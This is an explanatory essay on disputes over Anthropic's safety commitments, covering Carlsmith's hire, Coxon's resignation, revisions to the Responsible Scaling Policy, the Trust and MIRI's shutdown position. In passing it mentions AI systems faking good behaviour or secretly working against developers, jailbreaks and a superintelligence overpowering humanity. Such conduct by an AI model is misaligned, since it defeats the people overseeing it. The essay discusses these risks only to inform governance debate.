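- **Concentration of talent.** Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. This could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company and leave governments and nonprofits short of staff. Carlsmith accepts that he is making the problem worse.
- **Restrictions on speech.** He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval for public writing about his work there but could otherwise write freely, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He would keep its communications staff informally updated. He recognizes that social pressure and confidential information could still restrict him, and says that losing the ability to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave.
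- **Distorted views.** Colleagues might change his mind for bad reasons. He hopes that having published his main views already, and staying in touch with people who disagree, will protect him. He does not promise to resist all change, since his colleagues might turn out to be right.
- **Money.** A high salary and shares in the company could make him less willing to do things that would hurt its business. He planned to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably or see the shares lose their value.
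- **Implied endorsement.** People might trust Anthropic more because he works there. He accepts that his choice is evidence of some approval, since he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors. He wrote the essay partly to show how limited that approval is.

On the last point, he thinks he is much more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee or leader, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did. His reservations are a reason to be more careful about treating the number of safety researchers at Anthropic as a measure of their approval. Most recruits do not publish thousands of words about their reservations, so the public usually sees only that they joined.

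### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith believes that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He writes that Anthropic, his new employer, itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

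Carlsmith says neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky and find that existing knowledge is nearly enough, or to have AI systems solve the problem. Without that luck, developers would have to rely on AI systems weaker than superintelligence to make rapid scientific progress on alignment, even though those systems might have hidden faults or be working against them. Humans would find the results increasingly hard to check, and could not learn from a failure that ended in catastrophe. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year working out this plan, and the work left him more pessimistic.

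Carlsmith also denies that medical and economic benefits justify the present risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will if you do not. Anthropic's usual public case is much broader, since it also relies on the good that AI can do. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to continue, though he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone.

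One argument for shutting Anthropic down treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each participant gains by competing but all would be better off if nobody did. Under some decision theories, Anthropic should adopt the policy it wants every developer to follow, which would be to stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers plan to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice is not linked to theirs in the way the argument requires. His reply explains why other developers might not stop if Anthropic did, but he still needs his earlier claim that Anthropic does more good than harm to show that they are less dangerous because Anthropic continues.

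He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally and work only on advocacy or on alignment research that it makes public. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so against its commercial interests. Readers asked him what would have to happen first, and one compared his position with a personal view Karnofsky had given in an interview. Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to. If the danger was real but uncertain, his decision would depend on whether stopping would lead governments and other companies to act or only make people laugh at "crazy safety doomers".

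Karnofsky's test is sensible if the aim is to reduce total risk, but outsiders cannot easily hold a company to it. Anthropic could nearly always argue that its rivals would continue, and a judgment about political effects is much harder to check than a test of what a model can do. Carlsmith's essay does not offer a clearer threshold.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, yet Carlsmith had decided to work there anyway. The commenter thought he had ignored the option of opposing the company, perhaps by lobbying for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. The first commenter is right that the essay's concessions make a good case for a treaty, which Carlsmith says he would support in the right form. But they don't settle whether he should write Claude's constitution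 or lobby diplomats. Because he declined to explain his reasoning about what else he might have done, readers can't judge a large part of his decision.

### The objection about equity

A commenter raised a more serious objection in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, asking why Carlsmith was willing to accept shares in Anthropic. Someone who helps assess Claude's character might one day conclude that further training or release would be unsafe, and should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. The objection matters because much of Carlsmith's case depends on safety staff recognizing danger and acting on it, and on his own readiness to leave if he turns out to be wrong.

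Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he did not want to give up so much money casually, because he could donate it and because he cared about financial security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking about the problem, and perhaps give them up later if his role or the wider situation changed.

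The donation argument has some merit, since the shares could pay for a great deal of safety work. But he could keep most of that benefit and reduce the personal conflict by committing the shares to charity in advance. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares. Even a full pledge would leave some conflict, because the donor's favourite charities would get less money if the company did badly.

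The plan to decide later is harder to defend. Owning shares may distort a person's judgment, and Carlsmith would be relying on that judgment to decide whether to keep them. Waiting also makes the shares more expensive to give up if the company does well, and Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between March and November 2026.

Carlsmith made a better point about what the general rule should be. If only safety researchers had to refuse shares, and received nothing in return, capabilities roles would pay far more, and Anthropic would find it harder to recruit good people for safety. The company could avoid this by paying safety staff the equivalent in cash, which he mentions as a possibility. Fear of losing their salary or annoying their colleagues might still bias them, but their pay would no longer depend directly on the company's value.

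Others defended the shares on different grounds. Another Anthropic employee said they hardly ever thought about money when arguing internally for commercially costly measures, and that social pressure and status were bigger sources of bias. A sceptic answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Someone else suggested that colleagues might find a call for caution more persuasive from a person who would lose money by it. That is plausible, but outsiders would still have more reason to trust a safety assessment from someone with no shares.

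### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before any of his shares there had vested. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. This was a capabilities role, and 80,000 Hours believes this type of work, making models larger and training them on more data, contributes most to the arrival of dangerous AI.

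Coxon spent only a small part of those three years at Anthropic. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, cites a report that Coxon joined in July and notes that critics put his stay at only six weeks. Coxon no longer had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but he still held shares in OpenAI.

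In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly. He also said that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

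*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding by themselves whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. He felt that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing ahead.

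Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon suggested avoiding a race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, though he did not explain how governments would enforce it. He also asked researchers at AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Coxon himself left the industry and appeared at a protest that November.

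Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that he thought the company was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. His probability is a personal estimate that nobody can test in advance. His statement that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence, because he led the team that would be expected to know of one.

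Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three had safety roles, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the company's capabilities researchers believe.

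Anthropic's official response was more guarded. It did not immediately answer the Associated Press, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and later told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, paddo reports. Dario Amodei went further on 13 September, the day after he published his proposal to pace the frontier. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

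paddo argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger and then prescribed the opposite. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wanted technical progress to continue at a controlled pace. They did share some ground, since both feared recursive self-improvement and thought competition made it more dangerous. But they disagreed about whether Anthropic should keep building in the meantime, which was the reason Coxon had left.

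### What the two cases show about influence from inside

Although Carlsmith joined Anthropic and Coxon left, both thought that AI might kill everyone, that Anthropic understood this better than its rivals, and that competition could still push the company into disaster. Both favoured some form of restraint. They had very different jobs, so one can think that Coxon was right to leave and that Carlsmith was right to join. Losing a pretraining researcher reduces the company's ability to build more powerful models, while losing a safety researcher may mean it builds the same models with less knowledge of how to control them.

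The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's safety staff can speak openly about the general danger. Hubinger contradicted any suggestion that the company had alignment under control, and his chief executive then agreed with much of the criticism. It is weaker evidence that they can criticize a particular decision, such as releasing a model they consider unsafe. Anthropic had warned about catastrophe since its founding, so Hubinger's view of the danger was not far from its public position. Carlsmith's agreement with the company required him to get approval for writing about his work there, and he would be most likely to learn of such a decision through that work.

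Coxon's posts reached far more people than most insiders do. The first had about 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Lichtenberg notes that Mrinank Sharma, who had a safety role at Anthropic, drew only about a million views when he resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril". The comparison is a poor measure of who had the better argument, because public opposition to data centres had grown during the year and people share a popular post partly because others have.

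paddo thinks the replies from current employees made the difference, because they turned one person's claim into a disclosure. They probably did make Coxon harder to dismiss, especially given how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. This gives some support to the hope that insiders can act as witnesses. But they confirmed what senior people believed about AI, and did not reveal a hidden danger of the kind that defenders of working inside often have in mind.

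It is much harder to tell whether safety staff have changed what Anthropic does. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Amodei proposed pacing two months later, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Employees may have persuaded their leaders, but Anthropic co-founders signed the letter too, so the leaders may have been persuaded already. Most internal arguments are confidential, and a safety researcher who prevented a bad decision might not be able to tell anyone.

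Neither example shows a safety researcher persuading Anthropic to accept a large commercial loss. Carlsmith had warned against counting on that before he joined, and Coxon left because he thought the pressure to race would eventually win. The argument for taking a safety role at Anthropic is therefore strongest when the work would be useful even if the company never accepted such a loss, for instance because other developers could use the resulting methods. The argument is weaker for someone who mainly hopes to influence Anthropic when it has to decide whether to stop.

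## Disputes over whether Anthropic kept its commitments

Anyone who hopes Anthropic would stop at a critical moment has to rely partly on its word, so its record on earlier promises matters a great deal. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, made the fullest case against that record in November 2025. He thinks other frontier developers are worse, but he argues that Anthropic attracted money and staff by presenting itself as different, then came to behave much like the rest. He draws on both public evidence and unnamed sources.

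### The alleged promise not to push the frontier

In its early years, Anthropic said it planned to stay near the frontier without leading it. An early statement quoted by Samin rejects "racing ahead" and favours doing safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This describes a strategy, and the dispute is over whether Dario Amodei privately promised to follow it.

At least three people understood Amodei to have said something of the kind. Dustin Moskovitz wrote in a public comment, which later disappeared, that he believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, heard that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best models", and would let another company move first before catching up. Samin says that Nishad Singh, one of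 the FTX executives who invested in 2022, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

Training a powerful model does little to provoke a company's rivals unless the company releases it, which draws away their customers and shows them what is possible. A company that kept to a policy of not releasing frontier models could still study them without adding much to the race.

The first two generations of Claude fit the policy because both were weaker than the best public systems. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not fit it, as Anthropic said the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Later releases have routinely advanced the frontier too. The company did not say that its policy had changed.

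When one critic raised this with several employees at a social event, some replied that it had never been "an explicit commitment", though it might have been a priority for a while. The critic listed other possibilities: Amodei had been unclear, had changed his mind, had chosen reassuring words that didn't commit him to anything, or had lied. The critic thought even an innocent misunderstanding was serious, given how much money the company was raising and how dangerous its product might be.

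Nobody has produced a document containing the promise, and Samin is unsure whether Gwern understood Amodei's words as a commitment. But three people are unlikely to have independently imagined much the same policy, so Amodei probably did describe a policy of restraint. It is much less clear whether he promised to keep to it once the market changed.

Evan Hubinger answered differently in March 2024. He wrote that Anthropic used to think carefully about when to release models, but had replaced that approach with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the RSP, it would write commitments strict enough to prevent catastrophic risk and scale only within them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees often told him that any promise about the frontier had been vague, but that the RSP was explicit and he should hold the company to it. These assurances made the later changes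 to the RSP more damaging.

Some people outside Anthropic think it was right to push the frontier. One, who once worked at MIRI, said the world would probably be worse if staff had resisted more, but he also thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Another argued that if everyone worried about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who are not worried, and that the resulting delay is too small to justify doing so.

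A critic replied that Anthropic could have stayed slightly behind, guessing that a model 25 percent worse might not be much less profitable. That guess is doubtful in a market where many customers want the best model, but the company's case still has a gap, because access to frontier models for research does not require selling them first.

### Ellen's charge against the founders

In a September 2025 post, Remmelt Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI while giving safety as their reason. By his account, they first scaled the GPT models quickly at OpenAI, then founded a supposedly safety-first company that competed on capabilities. He argued that each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing they did later could make up for it.

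The journalist Karen Hao describes the first step in detail, in passages that Samin quotes. In 2019 Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips to OpenAI, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number. Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. By Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. This is close to the policy that Gwern says he heard three years later.

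One defence of early scaling is that it avoids a "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips improve, somebody may eventually use all the spare computing power at once, making capabilities jump too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Ellen replies that this argument assumes the technology is inevitable or desirable, and that societies can ban a technology, especially before they depend on it. A commenter who also disliked the overhang argument saw little evidence that anyone could have prevented these advances under current economic and political conditions.

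Ellen rejects scaling altogether because he believes nobody can control human-level general AI well enough to keep it safe. His verdict on Anthropic would therefore be the same even if it had kept every promise. He also leaves out the details of its safety research, which he thinks matter little or not at all. Someone who considers alignment difficult but possible could accept much of his historical account and still count that research in Anthropic's favour.

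Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He said he would have quit and spoken out years earlier if he had agreed with the essay. He did not address the claims individually, and some of his reasons rest on non-public information, so his reply is mainly evidence that a well-informed employee disagrees.

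### The secret non-disparagement agreements

Until 2024, some people who left Anthropic signed severance agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed. OpenAI gave up a similar practice in May 2024 after it became public. Anthropic did not publicly address its own agreements until July, when Habryka wrote that he knew of them.

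Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had recognized that routinely using these agreements conflicted with its mission and had already been removing the terms. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

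Habryka called that last remark a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was "very explicit" and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. Samin adds that at least one employee objected to the terms without success.

Critics have their strongest evidence in this dispute, because Anthropic admitted to the practice and Nanda described his own agreement. McCandlish spoke only of "some" agreements, and some may have been ambiguous, but his answer was misleading about agreements like Nanda's.

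Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has since ruled out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and it bars the company from keeping any remaining non-disparagement clause secret. Anthropic may still restrict other kinds of criticism. A departing employee might not always know whether theirs is protected, since a complaint about a rushed product launch could be both a safety concern and another kind of criticism.

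### Changes to the RSP before 2026

In the first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define evaluations for AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) before training its first model that needed ASL-3 protections.

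Anthropic removed the last two promises. Samin found no announcement or changelog entry for the removal of the promise about finances. Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise in version 2.0, in October 2024. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reproduces the company's announcement, in which it emphasized that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had dropped the ASL-4 promise, though Samin notes that it attributed the change to the wrong revision.

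The issue became more pressing in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), by a freelance journalist, argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The journalist later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history. An Anthropic employee objected that the policy did define the ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic had no idea when a model would need ASL-4, but the company had said much less about what the ASL-4 protections would be.

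A week before the same release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop employees from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if those employees had any access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has worked with Anthropic, thought this might significantly reduce the required level of security.

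Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the central promise, presenting the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 changed

GovAI calls version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the most significant update to the policy so far. The main differences are:

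| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic commits not to train or deploy it | Anthropic assesses the risk, publishes its reasoning and decides whether the benefits justify going ahead |
| Rivals' behaviour | The commitment applies whatever rivals do, but Anthropic may revise it if they make no similar one | The strict standard is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic must delay only in certain situations |
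| Safeguards for future models | Specific controls for each AI Safety Level, with little detail for the highest levels | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, with no fixed list of controls |
| Theft of models by states | Many readers understood ASL-4 to require protection against it | Anthropic plans ambitious security research and recommends a high standard to the industry |
| Safety goals | Safeguards that Anthropic must have in place before it continues | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and may change |
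| Public reporting | No requirement for regular Risk Reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

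Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay cover two situations. If it is clearly ahead in automating AI research, it must wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which Anthropic considers likely. The company could still choose to stop in that case, but it has not promised to.

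Version 3.0 did not remove the protections already in use, and Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures. The new Risk Reports can cover models that the company uses only internally. Compared with version 2.2, version 3.0 offers more information about the company's risks but much less of a promise to stop.

Anthropic has also kept changing the thresholds that trigger stricter measures. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. By July, Anthropic had replaced this with two tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The new tests are more concrete, but the second requires Anthropic to judge why progress has accelerated.

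### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky defended version 3.0 in a personal capacity on the day it took effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he had pushed for the change for about a year, and he presented it as a more effective way to reduce risk rather than a sad necessity.

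He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he helped to devise with METR in 2023. They were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that the law could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. Under an escape clause in METR's original proposal, a company could continue scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, but it would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

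Much of Karnofsky's case depends on what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the start of such a period might wait years for proof, and Karnofsky expects that governments would think it was crying wolf.

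Karnofsky also thinks the old policy created bad incentives inside Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Many people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive. The policy also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have such severe consequences.

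By contrast, he credits the RSP with making it harder to jailbreak Claude, or trick it into giving forbidden help, for certain uses such as making biological weapons. This required people in many departments to change production systems, handle customers' complaints and work with outside partners. He thinks it succeeded because the target was ambitious but achievable, and he wants the new safety roadmap to set more such targets. Habryka doubts this was much of a success because he believes a determined attacker can still get a forbidden answer after roughly ten hours of work.

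Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but says he cannot describe them precisely enough to make a commitment. He thinks a pause under present conditions would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors recruit and raise money.

Karnofsky is persuasive about ASL-4. Anthropic could have kept that promise only by stopping for years, which its leaders did not intend to do, so the promise gave outsiders false reassurance. The argument from the grey zone is less comforting. If convincing evidence of danger may arrive very late, a company that waits for it may never find a good moment to stop, and the flexibility Karnofsky values would then make little difference.

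### The replies to Karnofsky

Aysja Johnson appears to have made the most direct objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. She thought it misleading to describe the change as a natural revision of a living document, because people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the rule that it would pause if danger exceeded a threshold. Many saw that rule as the policy's main safety benefit, and some had based career decisions on it. She called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and thought the new policy was even less safe than the old one.

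Karnofsky answered that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the claim that people had relied on the promise, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He also cited a 2023 public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said he had been defending the clarity of the text, not claiming that it would never change. He added that the original policy had depended on governments turning such commitments into law, which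 now looked very unlikely.

Habryka was not satisfied, because a company that can withdraw a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient has not said when it will pause. "That's not how commitments work," he wrote. His argument is the stronger one. Hubinger was right about what the text literally said, but the critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and that turned out to depend mainly on whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. Habryka did not make the same criticism of Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent in their own conversations.

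The security promise may also have affected people's views on racing China. Habryka says he often told supporters of a race that China would steal the resulting models, and that they replied by citing Anthropic's commitment to security that could withstand state attackers. He had long argued that such security was impossible without drastic measures, and says that employees dismissed him as lacking expertise. Karnofsky now largely agrees with him about the difficulty.

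Before joining Anthropic, Hatfield-Dodds wrote down what would make him leave, and the list later included a severe or wilful violation of the RSP. He did not consider version 3.0 a violation, because "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He also thought that following the old version would not have led to good outcomes. His examples of real violations include misleading content in a Risk Report and breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead. A sceptic asked what protection the RSP offers if the company can always revise it first. The distinction between updating and violating is reasonable for an employee who believes the revision was wise, but it gives little reassurance to an outsider who cannot judge that.

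Another commenter questioned Karnofsky's claim that regulation requiring companies to pause was far off. Under the EU's code of practice for advanced models, companies are already supposed to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But companies largely assess those risks using their own frameworks, so the code may restrain them less than it appears to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many promises, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader asked where he had called it empty in advance. Anthropic could lose the support of people who had relied on its promises, such as Habryka's contacts, because of the revision, but Yudkowsky had no such support to withdraw.

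### Whether the Trust can restrain management

If company policies can change, it matters who can stop management from changing them. Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board. Samin doubts that this gives the Trust much power in practice. He had not seen an agreement between Anthropic and its investors, which was not public when he wrote, but he suggested that its terms might prevent directors appointed by the Trust from dismissing the chief executive. If so, they would have less formal power than OpenAI's nonprofit board had over Sam Altman.

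Samin also criticizes the Trust's choice of directors. He could find no evidence that one of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, cared notably about AI safety or the risk of extinction. A lack of such concern would not make Hastings a bad director, but the trustees' main purpose is to protect a public mission that shareholders might neglect, so critics want them to choose people with a known commitment to that mission.

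Other critics accept that the Trust has legal control but doubt that it uses that control. One pointed to a long period when there were only three trustees, and to their delay in appointing a director they were entitled to choose. The critic suspected that Anthropic's leaders had about as much influence over appointments as the trustees did. Hatfield-Dodds replied that there was no deadline, that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person, and that the board was by then full. He takes the Trust seriously enough that he would quit if Anthropic abolished it without a good replacement.

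Under the RSP, most Risk Reports do not need the trustees' approval, and the board only has to consult them to change the policy. The trustees could therefore have opposed version 3.0 without being able to veto it.

The trustees' power to choose directors is greater but takes longer to use. They could replace a board that ignored them, but doing so over a single model release would be drastic, and the model might be in use before they finished. Nobody in these disputes has cited a case in which the trustees overruled management. They may have prevented bad decisions in private or had no reason to intervene, but outsiders have little basis for assuming they would intervene in a crisis. Critics have asked Anthropic to publish the full Trust agreement, which would at least settle some of the legal questions.

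### What Samin asks of staff and applicants

Samin wants employees to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. He thinks Anthropic's leaders are good at explaining each broken expectation separately, so that staff accept every step without noticing the overall direction. Writing down a limit beforehand makes this harder. Hatfield-Dodds had written one down, but he still had to interpret it when the company changed its policy in version 3.0, which shows a weakness of the method.

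Samin also asks staff to ask Amodei and the board how Anthropic would recognize that alignment was very hard. In 2023 the company promised to act as though alignment might be very hard until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Hubinger said in December 2024 that new research on models that fake good behaviour was evidence against the easiest scenarios. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would have no way to control the technology. These statements are compatible, because a problem can be difficult without being impossible. But Samin found no account of what evidence would change the company's plans, or who would have to be convinced.

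Samin asks people who work on general AI capabilities to consider seriously whether to stop, or to press for stronger governance. He asks applicants for roles outside safety to consider whether Anthropic's leaders deserve their trust. He does not make the same request of safety researchers. He also accuses the company of lobbying against safety laws that it appeared to support, and thinks staff should demand an explanation.

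Lucie, a sympathetic reader, tried to summarize Samin's argument as saying that Anthropic's leaders either were still pursuing the mission and had good private reasons for their actions, or had abandoned it and were deceiving their staff. Samin rejected this summary. Another commenter found coordinated deception very implausible, because Anthropic employs many of the kind of people who had left OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought it more likely that well-meaning leaders held biased beliefs, described events in ways that flattered themselves, or failed to supervise colleagues who cared less about safety.

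Samin agreed that this was closer to what he thought. It makes his case more plausible, since it doesn't require hundreds of employees to miss a conspiracy, and it explains why he emphasizes governance so much. An employee who knows that Amodei is sincere has learned little about whether Anthropic would stop, because sincere leaders under commercial pressure can also persuade themselves that a promise no longer makes sense.

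## MIRI: no exception for a careful developer

MIRI would want Anthropic to stop training frontier models even if the company had kept every promise, because MIRI objects to what Anthropic is trying to build. The same objection applies to other developers, however good their records.

### From alignment research to a shutdown

MIRI came to this view after its own research failed. From about 2006 to 2012 it focused on building a community of people concerned about human extinction. In 2013 its focus shifted to agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, and in 2017 it began a more practical engineering programme. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

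Two developments then pushed MIRI towards politics. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which left less time for research. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week.

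Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive around this time, said that MIRI would now prioritize policy and communications over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope that governments would agree to "hit the brakes". Bourgon thought even this was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

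His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a note published with his explanation. She thought research was MIRI's real strength, and that over the next few years it could achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation. Her approach would have given MIRI a much stronger reason to care which companies were willing to listen than the plan it adopted did.

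MIRI's public statements soon became blunter. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) said the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and argued that nothing less would prevent AI from destroying humanity. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

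In autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It also published a position paper by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Such documents are the best guide to MIRI's official view, because its staff also argue about Anthropic in posts that express only their own views.

### Why the builder's care hardly matters

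Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book's central claim, which covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". If any of them builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, the book argues, everyone will die. The argument depends on five premises:

- A superintelligence could permanently overpower humanity.
- Developers cannot choose its goals. An automated process sets the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a model, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the model wants, or edit them to give it a different aim.
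- A system with the wrong goals would probably kill people as a side effect of pursuing them. A briefing by MIRI (2024) compares humanity to crabgrass on the site of a planned parking lot.
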